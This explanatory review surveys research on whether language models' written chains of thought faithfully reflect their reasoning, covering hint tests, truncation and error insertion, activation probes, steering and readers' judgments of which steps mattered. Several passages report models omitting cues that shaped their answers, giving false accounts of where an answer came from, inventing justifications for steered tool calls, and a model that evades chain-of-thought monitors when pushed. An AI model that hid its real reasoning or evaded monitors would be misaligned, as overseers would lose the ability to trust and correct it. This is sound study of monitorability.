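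In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues examined solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the text contains no such examination, and a careful reader could notice the gap. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new chat, it labelled the step invalid. This suggests that the model was able to check the step, though it doesn't prove that the model detected the fault while writing.

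### Cues too simple to need working out

Critics of the hint test argue that a model doesn't need to write down a cue like "the answer is B" to use it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that written steps let a model do what it can't do in a single forward pass. Using a professor's opinion doesn't require such steps. METR tested this by asking models to state immediately what answer a cue pointed to. For the three kinds of cue it copied from Anthropic's tests, every model almost always succeeded.

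Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests fail to distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text can't report everything in a computation spread across a large network, so some omissions are inevitable. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test, more than half of them in some models, passed other measures of faithfulness. But those measures test for other things, such as whether the answer depends on the written steps, so a chain of thought can pass one of them and still not mention the hint.

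This argument is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception, or as proof that the stated steps played no part in the answer. It matters less to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. Someone who mentions their opinion in a prompt and gets a reasoned answer that agrees with it would want to know whether the model would have agreed anyway, and an incomplete account leaves this out just as an unfaithful one does.

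### Disagreement about what counts as a mention

Faithfulness rates also depend on who or what reads the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The overall rate was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with a keyword search plus three LLM judges for the remaining cases, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The keyword figure is the least certain, because the paper's separate results for each cue imply a keyword rate of about 82%.

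The disagreement is greatest for the professor's opinion, where the combined method found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. Young gives the example of a response in which the model mentions the professor's suggestion of B, then reports that it also arrived at B after careful analysis. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

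Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems more relevant to someone judging the reasoning. The answer changed to B when the professor's opinion appeared, so reasoning that describes the agreement as independent is misleading even though it mentions the professor. But nobody has compared Sonnet's verdicts with human ones on these cases, so we don't know how often it applies the stricter standard correctly.

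The choice of method can change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the combined method (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Small details in how researchers present the cue can also change the results, as METR found when it varied how cues appeared in the prompt. METR notes that Anthropic had reported 60% faithfulness for a cue about an expert's opinion and 0% for one about the grader, the reverse of the order that Young found.

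We can therefore learn little about a model from a single published rate unless we also know which cues were used and how acknowledgments were counted. The evidence that omissions occur is stronger. In 1,069 of Young's cases, about 10%, neither Sonnet nor the more generous combined method found an acknowledgment. Some of these answers probably changed by chance, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

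### Influences that take several steps to use

METR mainly argues that traces are much more informative when a model has to work to use the cue. Its researchers wrote 131 cues of varying difficulty. In one, a note in a code repository gives the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The model has to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056, which is hard to do without writing anything down.

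METR paired the cues with competition-level mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a cue. A correct answer was almost certainly due to the cue, because an answer such as 4,056 is hard to guess. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. Among 21,272 responses where the cue was too complex to use without a chain of thought, it found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the cue nor showed the steps of working it out.

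The second half of that condition matters. In one of METR's examples, the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then carries out the rest of the cue's calculation. METR counts this trace as faithful in a relaxed sense because the working is visible, even though the model gives a false account of where it came from. By the stricter standard of acknowledging the cue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex cues.

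METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a cue. METR gave o3 the problem and the response, including the trace, but not the cue. o3 identified 99.3% of the responses that used a cue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% of the responses that used the simplest cues, which the models often failed to mention. On a very hard problem, a trace that reaches the right answer without a real solution looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a cue.

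Those results are less reassuring for everyday reading. The prompts pushed the models to use the cues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The detector was also told what to look for, using instructions that METR had refined on earlier examples. If such influences were rare, false alarms would be a problem. With a cue used in 1% of responses, the detector would flag about 1% of all responses correctly and 3.8% wrongly, so only about one flag in five would be right.

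Most hint tests also use multiple-choice questions, and a model can more easily write a plausible argument for any of four options than a plausible derivation of a whole-number answer such as 4,056. METR accepts that simple influences may leave no sign in the trace. Its examples include agreeing with a user's opinion and considering an applicant's race, sex or other protected characteristics when reviewing a résumé.

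## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A trace that omits an influence on the answer, as in the hint tests, may still contain steps that the answer depends on. A trace can also be complete and valid even though the model would have given the same answer without writing it. Researchers investigate whether the answer depends on the written steps by altering the text to see whether the answer changes, or by examining the model's internal activations while it writes.

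### Three tests on one example

A model that writes out the three divisions for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 may have needed them to get the answer, 21, or may have remembered the answer.

The truncation test cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. If the model answers 21 when the trace is cut before or just after the first division, it can reach that answer without the remaining lines. This doesn't prove that it didn't use them in the full response. The later divisions may have served as a check that would have changed the answer if it had failed.

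In the error-insertion test, a researcher changes a step and lets the model continue. Suppose the first remainder becomes 137 instead of 147. Correct divisions after that lead to 1, so a model that depends on the text should answer 1. If it still answers 21, it may have ignored the altered line or detected the error and corrected it. The text was irrelevant only in the first case, since a model has to use the line in some way to correct it.

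The third test uses a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers train the probe on activations from many responses to predict each final answer. If it can do this before the model has written any divisions, the activations already contain information about the answer. But a probe only finds a statistical association. The model may not use that information, and its answer may still change.

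None of the three can establish faithfulness by itself. An invented step can influence the next one as strongly as a true one, and a model can accurately describe a calculation it didn't need to write down.

### The first truncation and error tests

The first two tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an Anthropic assistant model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, far shorter than the traces of today's reasoning models.

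The researchers cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the forced answer matched the original. They summarised the results as the area over the curve, which is 0 if the answers match at every cut. If an average of 70% match across the cuts, the area is 0.30. They calculated the same figure for inserted errors. The table shows five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted errors | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
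|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets where it mattered least. Answers can also depend on the chain of thought without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA was second only to AQuA in how much the model's answers depended on the chain of thought, but accuracy there rose by only about one point. On HellaSwag, writing out the reasoning made the answers worse.

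One AQuA problem shows how the error test works and how it can mislead. In an imaginary population, 30% own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The right answer is 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2%. After an inserted error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counted this as a changed answer. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, so a model choosing the nearest option would have kept its original answer. The test would then have suggested that the model ignored the error, even though the model had used it in its calculation.

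Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of their inserted errors were plausible mistakes. Some of the others may not have been errors, and those would make the model seem less dependent on its written steps than it was.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer changed when the model could reason in writing. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. In a separate experiment with addition problems, larger models depended less on the written reasoning, and all the models depended on it less when the problems were easier. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may be preferable if faithful reasoning is important. However, a model that depends on its steps because it can't get the answer any other way may also make more mistakes.

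### Why difficulty matters

Whether the written steps affect the answer seems to depend largely on how hard the task is for the particular model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took correct responses, changed a single step at a point one quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some changes altered a number or an arithmetic operation, and others inserted a false claim, such as that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus.

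The table shows the share of continuations in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer. The model's ordinary accuracy on the same tasks is in brackets. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task set | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
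| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama followed errors more often on harder sets, and Llama, the weaker model, did so more often than Gemma on every set. Within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Jia and Mu consider this their cleanest evidence.

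They also report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of "explained deviance", which is only the part of the variation that their statistical model explains. For this calculation, difficulty was a ranking of four groups of tasks, so any other difference between the groups also counts as difficulty. The type of error can also matter a great deal. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of the numerical errors but only 18.6% of the false claims in words.

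The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, two human annotators found that the model followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets is the same but the differences are smaller.

When the final answer stayed correct, Jia and Mu used an LLM judge to decide whether the model had ignored the error or corrected it. The share classified as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. We can therefore put some trust in the rates at which these models followed errors, but much less in any claim about how often they ignore their own text.

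The DeepSeek model, which learned from a larger reasoning model, doesn't fit the pattern. It followed few errors and resisted them most on MMLU, although its accuracy there was higher than on the other sets and much lower than Gemma's. Jia and Mu attribute this resistance mainly to a habit of checking learned in reasoning training. However, they altered the steps the model wrote after its reasoning trace. If the intact trace was still in the input, the model could have used it to recover from the errors.

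When a reader finds an error in a trace on an easy task, the answer may well be right anyway, as it almost always was for Gemma on GSM8K. On a task near the limit of the model's ability, the model is more likely to have carried the error through to the answer. But researchers inserted the errors in these experiments, and a model may respond differently to errors it makes itself.

### Reading the answer before the text gives it

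Probes allow a similar comparison without changing the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used a corrected version of MMLU and the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, which usually require several steps of reasoning.

At successive points in each trace, they tried to determine the model's eventual answer in three ways:

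- A probe predicted it from the activations so far.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, as in the truncation test.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

A simple probe that used one token at a time did little better than chance. The successful version learned how much weight to give each token in the trace and combined their activations. The researchers trained it on MMLU questions, then tested it on 528 other MMLU questions and 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond.

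Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already strongly confident of an answer but keeps writing as though it were still deciding. On MMLU, the probe could often predict the final answer from the beginning, while the text reader could identify it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

They measured this by comparing how quickly the two methods improved over a trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95%, while the text reader's rises steadily from 40% to 95%. The slopes over the whole trace are 0.15 and 0.55, a gap of 0.40. A gap near zero means both methods gain accuracy at about the same rate, even if one is always ahead.

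| Model | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's gap almost disappears on the harder questions, but GPT-OSS's gap is still about half its size on MMLU. The contrast between performative and genuine reasoning is therefore much less clear for GPT-OSS.

The text reader's instructions also affect how we should interpret the gap, because they allowed it to give no answer if the text hadn't yet settled on one. A trace that goes through all four options before choosing one will produce a gap, even if the model would have changed its answer on finding a problem. The gap shows that the text states the answer late, but not that the text in between is useless.

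Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. One question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The other question asks what a line of Python code outputs. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2, but R1 then discussed how Python 3 differs and changed its answer.

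The researchers also tested whether they could stop R1 early and use the probe's answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the skipped text did not affect whether the answer was right, but the small loss in accuracy suggests that some of it did.

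### When a model writes "wait"

Readers often take backtracking as a sign of real thought. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's MMLU traces. They then compared traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout with all the others.

Turning points occurred in 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the rest. The higher rate where the model seemed less certain is some evidence that turning points reflect real uncertainty. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence is too strong. Of 522 traces, 215 were consistently confident. If both groups had the same average number of steps, about a quarter of all turning points would be in the confident traces.

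The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's prediction as at other times. The researchers didn't find the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the changes. The results also varied with the size of the window and the threshold for a large change. A reader who sees "wait" in a trace therefore has a slight reason to suspect the model was uncertain, but can't assume its answer was changing at that point.

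### Decisions before the first word

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model had decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, before it wrote any reasoning. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above one without, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe's prediction at the start of the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

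The prompt may explain much of this result. If a user asks for the weather and the only tool sets the volume, the prompt almost determines the decision. A program given only the prompt might also predict many of these decisions, so the result doesn't show that a model can settle the answer to a hard question in advance.

The researchers then tried to change the decision by adding a pattern to the model's activations, a method called steering. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A pattern from an unrelated task did not reverse any decisions.

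In one example, the user asks Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen replies that it can't play music. With steering, it writes in its reasoning that the tool doesn't match the request, then concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100. Such justifications were common. On one of the benchmarks, the two LLM judges agreed on a description of the reasoning in 58 cases where steering caused an unnecessary tool call. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call.

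This is good evidence that a model can write a plausible argument for a decision that something else caused. It is weaker evidence that the original decision came before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the pattern while the model was writing, so it could have affected each step of the text as well as any earlier tendency.

### Traces without sound content

If a model's steps helped only because they formed a valid argument, replacing them with meaningless text should remove the benefit. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots of up to the same length. The dots did not improve accuracy, and on some sets they lowered it slightly. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same. For the assistant they tested, the benefit seemed to come from the content of the text rather than its length or exact wording.

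Other experiments, however, suggest that models can learn to solve problems even when the steps they are trained on are irrelevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to solve mazes using examples that contained the steps of a search algorithm followed by the solution. They trained other models on examples whose steps had nothing to do with the maze. These models performed about as well as those trained on the proper steps, and in some cases better.

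The two results are compatible because Lanham's assistant had no training in how to use the dots, whereas the maze models had learned to produce their irrelevant steps. A model can apparently learn to write intermediate text that accompanies good answers without being a sound argument for them, which makes good answers weaker evidence that the steps are meaningful. The maze models were small and trained on a narrow kind of task, so their results don't establish that the traces of large reasoning models work in the same way.

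### Whether a trace is an explanation

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object even to calling this text "thinking", arguing that its resemblance to human thought can give users unjustified confidence in the answer. Their case rests partly on the maze experiments, which members of the same group ran. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can help communication, but warn against treating it as a sufficient explanation without testing what caused the answer.

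Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, are more optimistic about reading chains of thought for a different purpose, which is to find signs that a model intends to misbehave. They recommend doing this alongside other safety methods. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and call the opportunity fragile because decisions during development could make the text less informative.

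These positions conflict less than they seem to. A trace must give the real grounds for an answer to explain it, but monitoring only requires that misbehaviour leave some sign in the text often enough to be useful. METR's detector, for instance, could identify cue use even in responses that gave a false account of where the answer came from.

The main disagreement is about how much we can infer from the text when we don't know whether the model needed to write it. The tests suggest that this depends on the task. If the model can't solve a problem without writing, its text has to contain at least some of the intermediate results, and errors in those results are likely to affect the answer. The same kind of text may do little more than present the answer if the model could have given it immediately.

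Boppana and colleagues offer a plausible reason why traces can still be worth reading. Training rewards correct answers, which tends to keep the text relevant and free of blatant falsehoods. This training puts much less pressure on the model to be brief or to state early that it has settled on an answer. A reader can therefore find useful information in a trace, such as a misread condition or an assumption to check, without accepting the trace as an account of why the model gave its answer.

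### How far this applies to GPT-6 Astra

All these experiments used open-weight models, except those by Lanham and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and had access to its models. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the leading hosted models, because the developers withhold the raw traces and activations. The error-insertion results for different levels of difficulty come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and even R1 is now old.

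The evidence still points toward a problem, because more questions are easy for a stronger model, and the answers to easy questions depend less on the text. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe could predict the eventual MMLU answers of the largest model in the R1 family earlier than those of the smaller ones. A current frontier model may handle many everyday questions much as R1 handled MMLU, but it may still need to write out its steps on the hardest problems.

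OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and says it found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In the system card, OpenAI also commits not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, it doesn't explain how to define that limit.

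A fall in monitorability doesn't by itself mean that Astra's answers depend less on its written steps. The model's performance without a chain of thought would be more direct evidence, since measuring it amounts to a truncation test with the whole trace removed. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the model as much improved at performing without a chain of thought.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how several stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and to control what it writes in one. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the underlying model became better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes in its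 chain of thought.

OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, so it is risky to apply favourable results from older models to newer ones. This conclusion doesn't show how much of a particular Astra trace contributed to the answer.

### Recurrent depth

Astra also differs from most earlier models in its architecture. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, around 100 in modern frontier models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, and it has to write a token before it can compute any further. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the model sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block before it writes the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s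 Astra model could make future*, reports that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of Astra and that it can greatly reduce the computing power a model needs.

A looped model can do more of its work between one written word and the next, where a reader can't see it. In the divisor example, a model without loops might have to write down the remainders 147 and 21, while a looped model might do more of the divisions internally and write only the result. The intermediate values would then exist only as long lists of numbers, which researchers can at best partly interpret with tools such as probes.

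A reader could still check whether the written steps were valid. But a gap in the text would be harder to interpret, because the model might have skipped the missing step or done it without writing it down. Looping doesn't necessarily remove the chain of thought. Kahn writes that the final answer is the only natural-language output of such a model, but that can't be true of Astra, because OpenAI monitors its chain of thought.

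Nobody has established that recurrent depth caused Astra's fall in monitorability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than architecture.

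Both men spoke as employees of the company that made the choice, so their statements are not independent evidence. The November finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought means architecture can't be ruled out in principle. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether they have the loop.

Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies might use the method more extensively, until the written steps contained little of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard for chain-of-thought monitorability, with technical specifications.

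## Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Altering a trace can show that some of its text affected the answer. People who read traces often go further and say which part affected it. They might say that the model used a fact from the second line, or that a self-check prevented a mistake. These are claims about causes, which are easy to confuse with claims about logic. A step depends logically on an earlier one if it needs that step as a premise, and causally if the model would have written something else without it. In the divisor example, the line 147 = 7 × 21 + 0 depends logically on the line before it, which supplies both the 147 and the 21, but the model may have been able to write it without the earlier line on the page.

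### A test with 80 readers

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify causal dependence by reading. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solve 15 grade-school problems from GSM8K and divided the 30 traces into sentences. To check whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the target again. A language model rated the new sentence's similarity to the original on a ten-point scale. They counted the target as changed if the rating was 2 or lower and unchanged if it was 8 or higher, and excluded cases in between.

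Each of the 50 questions showed a problem, the trace up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences from earlier in the trace. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, typically spent about 44 seconds on a question, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

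Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Pooling the answers helped a little, as the most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions. The most popular choice was no more accurate on the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, although the abstract gives 42% for these. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and education, frequent use of AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

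Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, the latter worse than guessing. The difference is statistically significant, but the analysis accounts only for variation between participants, not between questions. There were only about 25 questions per model, so a few with a tempting wrong option could account for much of the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence that R1's traces are easier to understand in general.

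### The sprint question

One of the questions concerns James, who runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each of 60 metres. How many metres does he run a week? The four marked sentences are, in substance:

- A: James is doing sprints.
- B: He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each is 60 m.
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is C, although B seems the obvious choice because it contains the distance. Without C, the model instead begins a sentence about what it should find first.

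Deleting B makes no difference because the model can still get the length of a sprint from the question. Deleting C changes what the model does next. The model can reach the right answer, 540 metres, either way, and the test doesn't record whether the final answer changed. So C was decisive for the next sentence and B wasn't, even though B states everything the answer logically needs.

Repetition has the same effect in a problem about sheep. Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence that states the ratio, which the multiplication requires. Their choice counted as wrong because the trace repeats the ratio just before the target, so the model doesn't need the earlier sentence. The correct answer was the sentence stating that Seattle has 20 sheep.

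In a problem about buying glasses, the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," determines whether the model writes "Wait, is that right?" 17 sentences later. Without the opening, the model goes straight to stating the total. Perhaps a casual opening makes a later self-check more likely, but a reader can't work that out from the content.

Levy and colleagues publish eight questions on which at least half the participants agreed. The decisive sentence states a fact or sets up a calculation in all four questions that the majority got right, but is filler in two of the four that the majority got wrong. Eight examples are too few to estimate how common filler is among the questions people get right, but they suggest that people do better when the sentence that causes the answer also logically supports it.

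### What a deletion can show

The experiment is good evidence that readers can't predict which single deletion will change a later sentence. It is less clear whether they also misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because a deletion test can miss important steps and pick out unimportant ones.

Testing a step's importance by deleting it misses steps whose content appears elsewhere in the reasoning. The test also keeps every sentence between the deleted one and the target, so if the deleted step shaped those sentences, its influence is still in the text. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when an experiment lets reasoning models continue after an edit, they often write the removed idea again. It therefore proposes measuring a sentence's importance only when its content is absent from the whole trace.

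The test may exaggerate the importance of wording because the models always chose the most probable next token. If two continuations are almost equally likely, removing a "hmm" may be enough to change which one the model produces, and the test counts that the same as removing something the model needs. The problems were also so easy that both models solved all of them, so the answer was rarely in doubt, whichever sentence came next.

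The steps that measurably affect a later step can differ from those the text appears to build on, even when no human reader is involved. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a way to measure one step's effect on another by blocking the model's attention to the earlier step and recording how the probabilities of the words in the later one change. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared such measurements with the relations between steps expressed in the text, using competition problems solved by QwQ-32B. The measurements predicted those relations no better than picking the nearest steps. Models may use their text in ways that its structure doesn't reveal, or the measurements may be too noisy between distant steps. Both explanations could also apply to Levy and colleagues' result.

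### How much a step changes the odds

A step's effect on the final answer is closer to what most readers mean by "the step that mattered". Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this as the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will reach the same final answer as the original response. Q(s, a) is that probability after a is added. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the original answer.

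They give an example from a competition geometry problem. At one point the model suspects an error in the problem setup and decides to check again, which has no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it writes, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." That step leads it to a sign error and raises the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. With 50 continuations from each point, that would mean 26 reached the original answer before the step and 47 after it.

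Du and colleagues say that the two steps look indistinguishable from the text alone. That slightly overstates the similarity, since the second step names a specific possible source of error and the later text reveals the sign error. But readers couldn't tell from the text that, just before that step, the model had about an even chance of reaching the same answer.

The researchers call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability by more than ten percentage points. Fifty continuations are too few to detect such a change between two neighbouring points, so the researchers looked for places where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there. Such steps are rare, making up about 2% of steps for the small model Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on.

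### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can be essential and still have an advantage of zero. Suppose a model always carries out Euclid's algorithm correctly when it has room to write. The probability that it will answer 21 stays at 100% throughout, so none of the three divisions has any advantage, even if the model could never find 21 without writing them. The truncation test would detect this dependence because it forces an immediate answer, whereas the advantage test lets the model write whatever it still needs. Du and colleagues give an equivalent example from Boolean logic and accept this result. Their measure finds turning points in responses whose outcome was uncertain, but gives no credit to routine steps that the model performs reliably.

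This weakens one of the study's conclusions. With thinking mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from every point in the trace, including the first, up from 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But every continuation from the first step includes all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so the result shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, though it may still have to work the answer out as it writes.

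Advantage is more informative when something in the prompt changes how settled the outcome is. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose cases where the forum had clearly decided against the writer. Without any cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model sided with the writer 95% of the time, up from 37%.

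The traces were only slightly shorter with the cue, at about 16 sentences instead of 19. In the published example, the trace still goes back and forth about the writer's joke before agreeing with the expert. A reader would think the model was weighing its decision, but in most of these responses no single step made much difference to the decision.

### How well judges found the turning points

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading. These judges received the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to rate, so they had more information than a typical user, who doesn't have the correct answer. The researchers also fine-tuned language models, called critics, on thousands of measured examples to predict these effects.

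The score in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and the score is roughly the average precision as the judge flags more steps. Even a judge who knew each step's true advantage wouldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict labels from the other half.

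| Method | Responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | All | About 0.02 |
| Best judge without extra training (Qwen3.6-27B) | All | 0.065 |
| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 |
| Trained critics | Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | Both kinds | About 0.5–0.6 |

The best untrained judge did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Training brought the critics to roughly half the ceiling on responses with wrong answers and a fifth or less on responses with right answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that a critic ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers for the better critics, and 8% to 16% were consequential in responses with right answers.

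Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in many wrong responses is the one that states the answer, and a critic can learn to flag that step without understanding what went wrong earlier. The difference also depends on how progress is measured. When Du and colleagues measured progress towards the correct answer instead of the model's own, the critics did worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on right answers as on wrong ones. It is therefore too early to conclude that turning points are generally harder to see in successful reasoning.

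The type of step gives readers some indication of whether it mattered. *Thought Anchors* found that, in a small model trained on R1's output, sentences that planned or expressed uncertainty had more influence than those that calculated or recalled facts. Du and colleagues also found that steps expressing uncertainty were often among the most likely to be consequential, but with thinking mode on, calculations ranked high too. It is probably sensible to look for turning points near expressions of doubt, though most of these expressions will still have little effect because consequential steps are so rare.

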